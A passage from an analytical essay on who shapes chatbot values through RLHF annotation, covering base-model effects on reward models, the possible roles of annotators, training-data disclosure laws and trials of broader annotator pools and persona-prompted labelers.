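Only the test by Ali and colleagues isolates the effect of the annotators, and it covers one subject area. In the judge test, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel, but the test measured choices between answers, not the opinions of a model trained on those choices.

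### The same labels on different base models

The evidence is strongest for the influence of pretraining. Christian and colleagues report that in ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently the models ranked possible one-word answers. The other 73% includes differences in preference data, training methods and model size, so it doesn't measure the annotators' influence.

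To describe the differences, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual achievement, such as "success") and "communion" (relationships, such as "family"). They used 54 prompts, each worded differently, to ask for the greatest or worst thing ever. Of the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words.

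The gap between Llama and Gemma reward models trained on identical data narrowed with more preference pairs, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce it substantially. A gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma remained even after 100,000 pairs. In two reward models from another team, the gap was still large after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

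These experiments used small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, one family's preference for "Freedom" and the other's for "Love" generally grew with model size, so larger reward models might need even more data to overcome these preferences.

The starting models in these experiments had already gone through Meta's and Google's post-training, which used human feedback, so some of the inherited difference could come from earlier annotators. But those annotators can't be the whole explanation, because versions that had only been pretrained showed the same contrast. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different test, based on how people balance honesty and kindness in polite speech. It found that the base model and its pretraining data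 had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

A seed of 2,000 pairs is a fiftieth of the amount that brought the Llama and Gemma models closer together. It could still change a model's answers on a subject that many of its pairs address directly, such as smacking toddlers. On subjects the seed hardly covers, an audit of the finished model will probably detect mostly the base model's leanings. Auditors can check this by asking the same questions of the base model and of versions saved after each training stage, if the developer has released them.

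## Who answers for values learned from a few people

Even when we know which stage of training gave a chatbot its opinions, who is responsible for them depends partly on what the annotators were supposed to be doing, which developers rarely make clear. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a model on people's judgments. Annotators may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own to decide how the model behaves.

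Suppose 40 contractors compare two answers to a parent who asks whether to smack a toddler. Twenty-four prefer the answer that advises against it, and 16 prefer the one that leaves the choice to the parent. The developer keeps only the majority verdict. A model trained on it then labels 10,000 new pairs about disciplining children and nearly always picks the answer that opposes smacking. Whether anyone did anything wrong depends on which role the contractors had.

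### Annotators as stand-ins for the developer

If annotators extend the developers' judgment, they should answer as the developers would, and the developers can overrule any label they dislike. It then makes sense to hire people who agree with the developers. It also makes sense to settle disagreements by majority vote, because a disagreement only means that some annotators guessed the developers' answer wrong. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

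A small seed is not a problem in this role. If the developers oppose smacking, one annotator who knows their view is enough, and the 16 dissenters have misread that view. The 10,000 machine labels are also fine if the developers would agree with them. The developers can check by judging a random sample themselves. If they agree with all the labels in a sample of 300, they would probably reject fewer than 1% of the rest.

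The developers answer for everything, which Coyne counts as an advantage because it makes clear who is responsible for harm. The drawback is that a few people at a company decide for everyone who uses the model. Coyne accepts this for style, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks and outsiders have little claim to decide, but it is harder to accept for advice about hitting children.

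### Annotators as witnesses

Annotators can give evidence about facts, such as whether smacking harms toddlers. Expertise matters here, and 40 contractors may know no more than the developers do. Asking many people can partly make up for this. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 40 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But people with a similar upbringing or the same instructions tend to make the same mistakes, and the 10,000 machine labels add no independent opinions.

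If annotators are also used as evidence of what a community believes, they should resemble that community, and the label should preserve the 60/40 split. In a random sample of 40, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The real uncertainty is larger because contractors aren't a random sample. The developer's mistake here is to turn a rough estimate of a divided community into thousands of labels that nearly all reflect the same view.

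In Coyne's view, responsibility is shared a little when annotators act as witnesses, because a developer has good reason not to interfere with sound evidence. A developer who consulted pediatricians could fairly point to their advice if it turned out to be wrong, but one who asked 40 contractors a medical question would have a much weaker excuse. The contractors are responsible only for judging honestly and carefully.

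### Annotators as decision-makers

If annotators have authority, their labels count because of who they are, whether or not the labels are correct. Coyne compares a group of annotators with this authority to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developers even when the developers disagree. No single annotator has this authority, but a group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agree to follow its decisions.

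The 40 contractors meet neither condition. Their small number isn't the main obstacle, since juries are even smaller. Still, a random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. It is also unclear which population the contractors would have to represent. A chatbot answers parents in many countries, and 40 people who represent the United States have no obvious right to decide for people elsewhere.

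Machine labeling adds a problem that Coyne doesn't discuss. The contractors voted on one pair, and the model then labeled 10,000 others, including cases the contractors may never have considered, such as a child who keeps running into traffic. A legislature that delegates decisions knows it is doing so and can take the power back. To have real authority, annotators would need to know about the later labels and be able to review and reject them.

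Coyne's example of this role is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label something new, and the system's user chooses which groups form the "jury" and in what proportions. This is an awkward example of annotators' authority, because someone else picks the jury. But the choice is explicit, so others can hold the user accountable for it.

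Coyne recommends separate labeling processes for different kinds of question. For the smacking prompt, experts could judge whether smacking does harm, and a representative sample could show what a community accepts. A body with binding powers could decide whether a chatbot should take sides at all. The developer would still have to weigh these answers against one another, and Coyne does not say how.

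### When a developer mixes the roles

Some of these roles can't be combined. Screening annotators for agreement with the developers removes the independence that would give the annotators authority and makes their judgments unreliable as evidence of public opinion. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. People may accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are drawn at random from the public.

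Vague instructions can accidentally mix the roles. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Given the smacking prompt, one contractor might follow what seems to be company policy, another might give a personal opinion, and a third might guess what most parents would accept. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why annotators often disagree. That is plausible but needs testing, which a developer could do by giving similar groups the same pairs with instructions that specify different roles.

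A developer can also describe one role in public and use another in practice. Coyne calls a possible result "responsibility laundering". For example, a company's staff might screen the participants and write the guidelines, and the company might then announce that the public chose its model's position on smacking. The public would then seem responsible for that position, although the company had kept control.

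### Three meanings of "representative"

Critics often ask for more representative annotators, but they may mean any of three standards, and a seed group can meet one while failing the other two. The annotators might match a population in the share of each group. They might include the people whom the model's answers affect, whatever their share. Or they might have the power to decide, as elected representatives do.

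| Invented seed of 40 people | Matches the population | Includes those affected | Lets them decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who match the census, with labels the developer can overrule | Yes, on the traits measured | Only by chance | No |
| Parents of toddlers, adults whose parents hit them, and child protection workers, all hired as advisers | No | Yes | No |
| Members of one parents' association, with a vote that binds the developer | No | In part | Yes |

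The answer affects toddlers most, but they can't label anything, so including them always means finding someone to speak for them.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for including varied people because knowledge is spread across a society and comparing viewpoints exposes blind spots in each. This reason doesn't depend on matching a population. People in marginalized positions, for example, may notice problems that others miss. Individual annotators therefore don't have to be balanced, because balance can come from combining people with clear and opposing views. The argument works only if the training method preserves those views, which a majority vote doesn't.

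The right standard for a group of annotators depends on their role. Annotators who stand in for the developer don't need to be representative in any sense. A survey of community opinion needs annotators who match the community, while an inquiry into harm needs people who have experienced it, even if they are few. If annotators are meant to have authority, they need the power to decide, and there must be a fair way of choosing who gets that power.

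### Rules from the developer, cases for the labeler

There is a good argument that developers, rather than annotators, are the people to worry about. Developers write the instructions, screen the workers, and publish general statements of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Each company controls the text of its own document, even when it consults outsiders. Anthropic says it based some of its constitution's principles on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, but it chose that source and decided how to use it.

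If a model labels answers according to such a document, the document's authors can influence millions of labels without any annotators. In Coyne's terms, the authors extend their preferences through the principles they choose, while the model's pretraining supplies a kind of evidence about what words such as "harmful" mean to people. Someone who objects to the result would do better to challenge the authors than to ask for different annotators.

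General rules leave contested cases to whoever applies them. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that human reviewers evaluate responses on criteria "such as quality, helpfulness, safety, and accuracy." Like the principles in Constitutional AI, these criteria don't settle what a model should say about smacking children. Reviewers may have fuller guidelines that aren't public, but no guideline covers every case. The people who write the rules therefore have the most influence on questions they addressed, and the labelers have the most on questions the rules leave open.

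Labeling contractors can also write rules for annotators. Tom's Guide, in *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, reported that a list from the labeling company Surge AI had leaked. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge AI had reportedly created on its own. If that is correct, annotators who followed the list were applying Surge AI's judgment rather than Anthropic's, and an outsider who read only Anthropic's published principles would not have known this.

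### Where the record breaks

A developer can record who gave a human label, when, and under which instructions. No person gave a machine label, so the best available record is the version of the labeling model, its instructions, and the seed labels that model learned from.

How far such a record can trace a label back to people depends on the method. In Skywork's pipeline, a log of the human-labeled examples that the language models imitated would link each machine label to particular human judgments, though it wouldn't show how much each judgment influenced the label. In Spread Preference Annotation, the seed data influences labels only through the model's weights, so there is no short list of examples behind each label.

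Self-training makes labeling mistakes hard to undo. If a developer discovers that one contractor labeled carelessly, deleting that person's labels leaves in place the machine labels derived from them. The developer has to retrain the labeling model, label the pairs again and retrain the final model. Without a record of which version of the labeling model produced each label, nobody can tell which labels to replace. Many datasets don't identify annotators, even by an anonymous number, so nobody can find all of one person's labels.

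Reusing datasets also leaves a gap in the record of who answers for their values. The HH-RLHF researchers said they wanted to test training techniques rather than define "helpful" and "harmless". Coyne classes the workers as witnesses, but this stated purpose suggests that the researchers hadn't settled on any of the three roles for them. Meta reused the labels for Llama 2, so judgments collected for an experiment helped shape a product.

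Anthropic could fairly say that it collected the labels for research, and Meta could say that it hadn't hired the workers. The workers had done what they were asked. Meta still seems the most answerable for how Llama 2 behaved, because it chose the data and could test the finished model before releasing it. By the same reasoning, an annotator can't answer for thousands of machine labels they never saw, but a developer can inspect a sample and decide whether to use the rest.

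### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began on August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

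The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment, but it requires only a "narrative description" of data that people labeled for the developer. Developers must report AI feedback as synthetic data, but they don't have to report using AI to "clean or enrich" data. A pipeline that relabels existing pairs, as Skywork's did, could arguably fall under either category.

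Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that type, such as text. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A preference dataset of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 tokens each has 100 million tokens, 1/3,000 of the threshold, so the developer could reuse it and give only a general description of it.

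Since January 1, 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. For labeled data, the summary must cover "the types of labels used". A developer could apparently comply by writing that the labels rank pairs of answers, without saying who ranked them.

| Information about the labels | EU public summary | California law |
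|---|---|---|
| Whether people labeled data for the developer | Yes, in a narrative description | Not explicitly, only the types of labels |
| Number of annotators | No | No |
| Annotators' backgrounds | No, only demographic features of the data where readily available, relevant and practicable | No |
| Annotators' instructions | No | No |
| Use of AI-generated training data | Yes | Yes |
| Which models generated it | Names of models on the market, and information about others | No |
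| Share of labels that models produced | No | No |
| Reused preference datasets | Names of large public ones only | Sources or owners, in a high-level summary |

Developers disclose little about annotators. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences on the data that people made for the company. They mention OpenAI's vendors and "experienced professionals" who created examples of office work, but not how many people took part or whether anyone compared answers. The summary names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, so readers can trace that data to earlier models, but not to the people whose judgments trained those models.

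Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material but doesn't identify whose preferences they were. Anthropic mentions only physical texts under "other sources", where the Commission's template places human-labeled data. It identifies the models that produced synthetic data only by type, such as "large language models".

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, it counts 80 published summaries and 46 models that appear to lack a required one, and it cites press reports that the AI Office is investigating. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. Pleias, a small developer, received an A+ for both, so better summaries are possible.

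The grades contain little information about annotators, however. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the 242 criteria behind the grades in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, and only 28 concern synthetic data and "other sources" combined. They also note that developers will probably meet most of the Act's other requirements through confidential documents, so regulators may learn things that the public doesn't.

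California's law is even looser. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, points out that the statute doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and general.

### The annotators' own position

Annotators are often contractors who work for a developer through another company. Anthropic commits to using only platforms that believe in fair pay and maintain safe workplaces, according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies. These promises cover working conditions but give workers no say in how Anthropic uses their labels. It would be unfair to blame contractors for a model's values when they follow someone else's guidelines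 and can lose work by disagreeing.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) propose "reflexive annotating", in which annotators consider how their background affects a judgment as they make it and can explain where the judgment comes from. The researchers recruited 30 crowd workers and later interviewed five of them. Participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlighted the passages that mattered, marked which parts of their identity were relevant, and explained why.

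The explanations contained information that a rating would have lost. One woman liked the beauty advertisement's phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. The relevant part of a person's identity also changed with the text. One participant mentioned her gender when judging the job advertisement and her ethnicity when judging the beauty advertisement. Another rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

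The method also placed new demands on workers. Some recalled painful experiences or felt guilty about their advantages, and others wrote very little, perhaps to avoid the effort or the exposure. Some chose an identity label that didn't fit their explanation. The study had no comparison group and trained no model, so it doesn't show whether reflection produces better labels or a fairer chatbot.

Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour. At 16 minutes per item, including the introduction, 2,000 items would take about 530 hours and £4,800 in pay. That is impractical for millions of labels but affordable for a small seed, especially if developers ask for explanations only on contested prompts. They could then give a machine labeler the reasons along with the verdicts.

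Reflexive annotating is most useful when annotators act as witnesses, because it helps a developer judge how much to rely on their evidence. It doesn't give them authority, since the developer can read every explanation and still ignore it. It also puts their privacy at risk. Arzberger and colleagues warn that details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined, so a record that makes labels easier to trace could also expose the people who gave them.

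## Trials of wider and more varied seeds

The obvious remedy for a seed that reflects too few people is to include more people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, let members of the public write a model's principles in 2023. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which people ranked chatbot answers. The company used the results to revise its Model Spec. At Meta, Zhang and colleagues recruited thousands of annotators for the Community Alignment dataset and gave them more varied answers to choose from.

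| Project | People | Recruitment | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | A survey company matched them to US adults by age, gender, income and region | The researchers, who selected and reworded the public's statements |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 | Residents of 19 countries who could read English, about a third of them in the US | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
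| Community Alignment | 3,603 | A labeling platform hired them in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Whoever trains a model on the public dataset |

None of the three teams followed its new seed through repeated rounds of self-labeling.

### Principles written by the public

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers admitted only people who had heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

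To choose among these, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants by how they had voted, which produced two opinion groups. Each statement's score was

$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$

The cutoff was about 0.723. If both groups supported a statement at the same rate, it needed just over 85% of each to pass. A statement would fail if everyone in one group but only 70% of the other supported it.

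This rule stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it also excludes any principle on which they disagree. If one group wanted a chatbot to advise against smacking toddlers and the other wanted it to leave the choice to parents, neither principle would pass. The labeling model's choice would then depend on what it had learned earlier. The rule also gives little protection to people who are too few to form a group. If the two groups are equal in size and 5% of all participants, all in one group, reject a statement that everyone else supports, its score falls only from 1 to 0.9.

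The researchers set the cutoff to keep 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a similar amount of text. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

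The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Constitutional AI relies on machine labeling, so the public's principles passed through one stage of it, and some differences between the models remained afterward. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. The public's model also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test.

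On OpinionQA's survey questions, however, the public's model matched every political group's views two to three percentage points less closely. Huang and colleagues think it did so because it declined to give an opinion more often. A cross-section of Americans had apparently asked for a chatbot that stays out of politics rather than one that shares their views. The model would score lower for declining in an audit that compares its opinions with the public's, even if the public wanted it to decline.

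Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution, and they did not report asking participants to check the machine-made labels. Both models also used the same human labels for helpfulness, so the public's input replaced only part of the seed.

### A consultation on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

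The 80% figure depends partly on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this interpretation, so the test did not compare the public's views with the document alone.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt requests to allow tailored political content and erotica. The company says its reviewers considered risks that participants could not see in single conversations, such as mass manipulation. That concern is reasonable, but it means participants were witnesses rather than decision-makers, in Coyne's terms. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as helping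 "keep humanity in control" of AI, which seems too strong for a process in which the company can reject any proposal. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

OpenAI's models therefore received only a change in the wording of a document. The reasoning model had tested its proposed wordings by having a model rank the answers under each one, and it kept the wordings that improved agreement with the participants. But OpenAI did not report whether the final wording changed a chatbot's answers, or what happened when models used it to label training data.

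A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made more direct use of the participants' own words. The participants had also rated and written criteria for good answers, and *CoVal* turned these into two scoring guides. The full guide keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. For the core guide, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four that were popular and compatible.

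A prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal shows the effect of this pruning. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version contains neither criterion. Its four criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

To test the guides, 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. With either guide, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The two guides agreed on about 90% of pairs, so the core version kept most of what the average participant wanted. An average can't show whether the core version also kept what minorities wanted, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that averages often reflect the dominant views among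 participants. They used the guides to score existing models and did not report training a new one.

### Giving annotators a real choice

Meta's project began with a survey that shows why recruiting more people may not be enough. The polling company YouGov asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose among answers written to express different values. Some answers were more traditional and others more secular, for example, and some emphasized security and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

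For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues therefore told a model to write three answers at once that represented different values, and added one ordinary answer. Annotators compared these four at the start of each conversation. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Each annotator made about 65 comparisons on average, while the 115 annotators for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, made an average of almost 1,500 each.

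The main training experiments tested the method of varying the answers, not the dataset's human labels. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as an annotator who always favored one kind of value, such as traditional values. They then trained Llama models on GPT-4o's choices and measured how often each trained model's answers fit the favored values better than the original model's.

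Training barely worked when the candidates were ordinary answers. The trained models won only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the candidates came from a single model but were deliberately varied, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the exact percentages may be too favorable, but it did so in every condition. The difference is strong evidence that recruiting people with different values achieves little if they all have to choose among similar answers.

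The machine labels in the experiment came from GPT-4o, which was instructed to favor one value and hadn't learned from the labels of a varied group. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing whether a labeler trained on Community Alignment would preserve the differences among that dataset's annotators when it labeled new answers.

Later rounds of self-training would also need varied candidates. Yuan's and Kim's pipelines use ordinary samples from the current model, so a labeler would have little chance to act on any differences it had learned.

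### Keeping a record of who chose what

The value of a wider group also depends on whether the dataset records who gave each label. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no training method can reliably recover people's average scores from pooled comparisons, even with only two annotators and unlimited data. If both annotators choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the average gap between the answers' scores is 0.41. If one chooses A 99% of the time and the other 21%, the pooled figure is still 60%, but the average gap is about 1.6.

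An anonymous ID on each label lets a developer tell these cases apart if each person makes enough comparisons. Community Alignment has such IDs, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap reduces the number of prompts covered, since ten labels on one prompt could have gone to ten different prompts. But Ali and colleagues got better results in an experiment by keeping every rating, which suggests that the overlap can be worthwhile.

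With IDs, a developer can also learn separate weights for each person. A simple version gives person i's score for answer x as

$r_i(x) = r(x) + w_i \cdot f(x)$

Here r(x) is the score that everyone shares, f(x) is a list of the answer's features, such as its length or how firmly it gives advice, and wᵢ is how much more or less than average this person values each feature.

Personal weights need a lot of data. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Even if all of a person's comparisons involved the same feature, the estimate of how often they prefer it would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 67 comparisons and 22 points with 19. Few comparisons involve any particular moral question, so a developer would usually know much less about a person's view on smacking.

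A model can make up for thin data by learning from similar people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that combines annotator IDs with demographic details. It passes each judgment to two or three of several small subnetworks, which can specialize in how different groups rate. On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 annotators, it predicted ratings better than every competing model for every demographic group. On a safety dataset in which demographics had little to do with the ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. The added complexity seems to help only when groups differ in how they rate.

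Even with predictions of everyone's choices, the developer must decide which label goes into the training file. The developer could average the predictions or, as in the theory of Falahati and colleagues, draw a different preference for each choice. Always taking the majority's predicted choice discards the differences between people again.

Weighting groups is simpler. If 2 of 40 annotators belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population, the developer can count each of them four times and everyone else about 0.84 times. But the result depends heavily on those two people. By the measure applied earlier to WebGPT's contractors, the 40 annotators would be equivalent to only about 27 equal contributors. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no annotators.

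### When candidate answers repeat

A reward model's ranking of answers can also change even when the annotators' opinions stay the same. With the standard training method, the ranking follows each answer's average win rate against all the other answers in the dataset. An answer that appears several times in slightly different words counts several times in that average.

In an invented example, a model writes three answers about smacking children. Answer A advises against it, B leaves the choice to parents, and C declines to discuss it. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 55%, so A ranks first. If the model adds a second refusal that annotators treat exactly like the first, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's rises to 60%, so B ranks first.

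Near-duplicates are a particular risk when a model generates the candidates, because its answers tend to resemble one another, as Meta's survey showed. If a model produces many differently worded refusals, they could affect the ranking as much as the annotators' opinions do. In self-training, each round's candidates come from the latest model, so the distortion could grow if the model's answers become more alike, though Procaccia and colleagues did not test this.

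Their solution gives less weight to answers that have close neighbors. Imagine every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight w is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. During training, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights, and the final ranking follows the weighted average win rate:

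$\sum_y w(y)\, P(x \text{ preferred to } y)$

If the two refusals share the weight that one had before, A's average against its rivals returns to 57.5% and B's to 55%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a copy changes the learned scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original.

The researchers also tried the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions that emphasized romance scored highest at first, but descriptions that emphasized art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies.

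No people took part in the Paris test, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The proof also assumes that many annotators compare every pair of answers, but most answers in real datasets appear in only one comparison. More seriously for questions of value, it assumes that people feel similarly about answers that lie close together. "Smacking is acceptable" and "smacking is unacceptable" differ by two letters, and software that measures similarity might place them close together, in which case weighting would treat opposite opinions as near-copies.

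### Asking a model to stand in for a missing group

The cheapest way to fill a gap in the seed is to tell a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 openly released models and ratings from 971 people, who had judged how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, and how polite work emails were. They compared each model's spread of answers with each group's, using the same kind of score as OpinionQA. When the models were not told to answer as a member of any group, their answers were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

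Adding a demographic profile, such as "woman" or "Black", improved the match for 10 of the 11 models that had only been pretrained. For models trained to follow instructions, which developers would normally use as judges, it made almost no difference on average. Among these models, the match improved for White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or only a high school education, but got worse for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees.

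The models seem to have acted on stereotypes. The table shows how far some groups' ratings actually differed from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the profile shifted the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Group and rating | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
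| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else, but the models portrayed them as more easily offended. The models moved in the wrong direction on Asian annotators' politeness ratings.

On offensiveness, the "Black" profile lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of a model's answers one step further away on the five-point scale. The exaggeration alone doesn't explain this, since a shift of 0.080 should still end up closer to 0.052 than no shift would. The models were probably already rating the comments as too offensive, so a further increase moved them away from people of every group. Combining "woman" and "Black" increased the loss to 0.087. Bigger models were no better at adopting a profile.

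These results come from English texts with about six ratings each, so they give only a rough estimate of any one group's views on a single text. The study also covers ratings of single texts rather than choices between chatbot answers. Even so, Occhipinti and colleagues have good reason to warn developers against using such prompts instead of recruiting people, because the method did the most harm to groups it might be expected to help.

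Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about using synthetic ratings as a supplement. They prompted language models to produce ratings for groups with few annotators, and these agreed moderately well with human ratings. They then mixed the synthetic ratings with real ones, and the best way of mixing them depended on the dataset. But a Llama model that had not been trained on the annotators' ratings predicted them so badly that the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

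The two studies are compatible if synthetic ratings fill small gaps in a group that already has some real annotators, because a developer can compare the synthetic ratings with the real ones and discard those that don't fit. A developer can't make this comparison for a group with no annotators. Neither study tested a chatbot that trains on synthetic ratings and then labels its own answers. If the ratings contain a stereotype, self-labeling could repeat it in every round.

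Meta and OpenAI also had models imitate different points of view when they collected people's choices, but only to write the candidate answers. This is less risky because people still chose among the answers, and an annotator who saw a caricature of their own opinion could rank it last.
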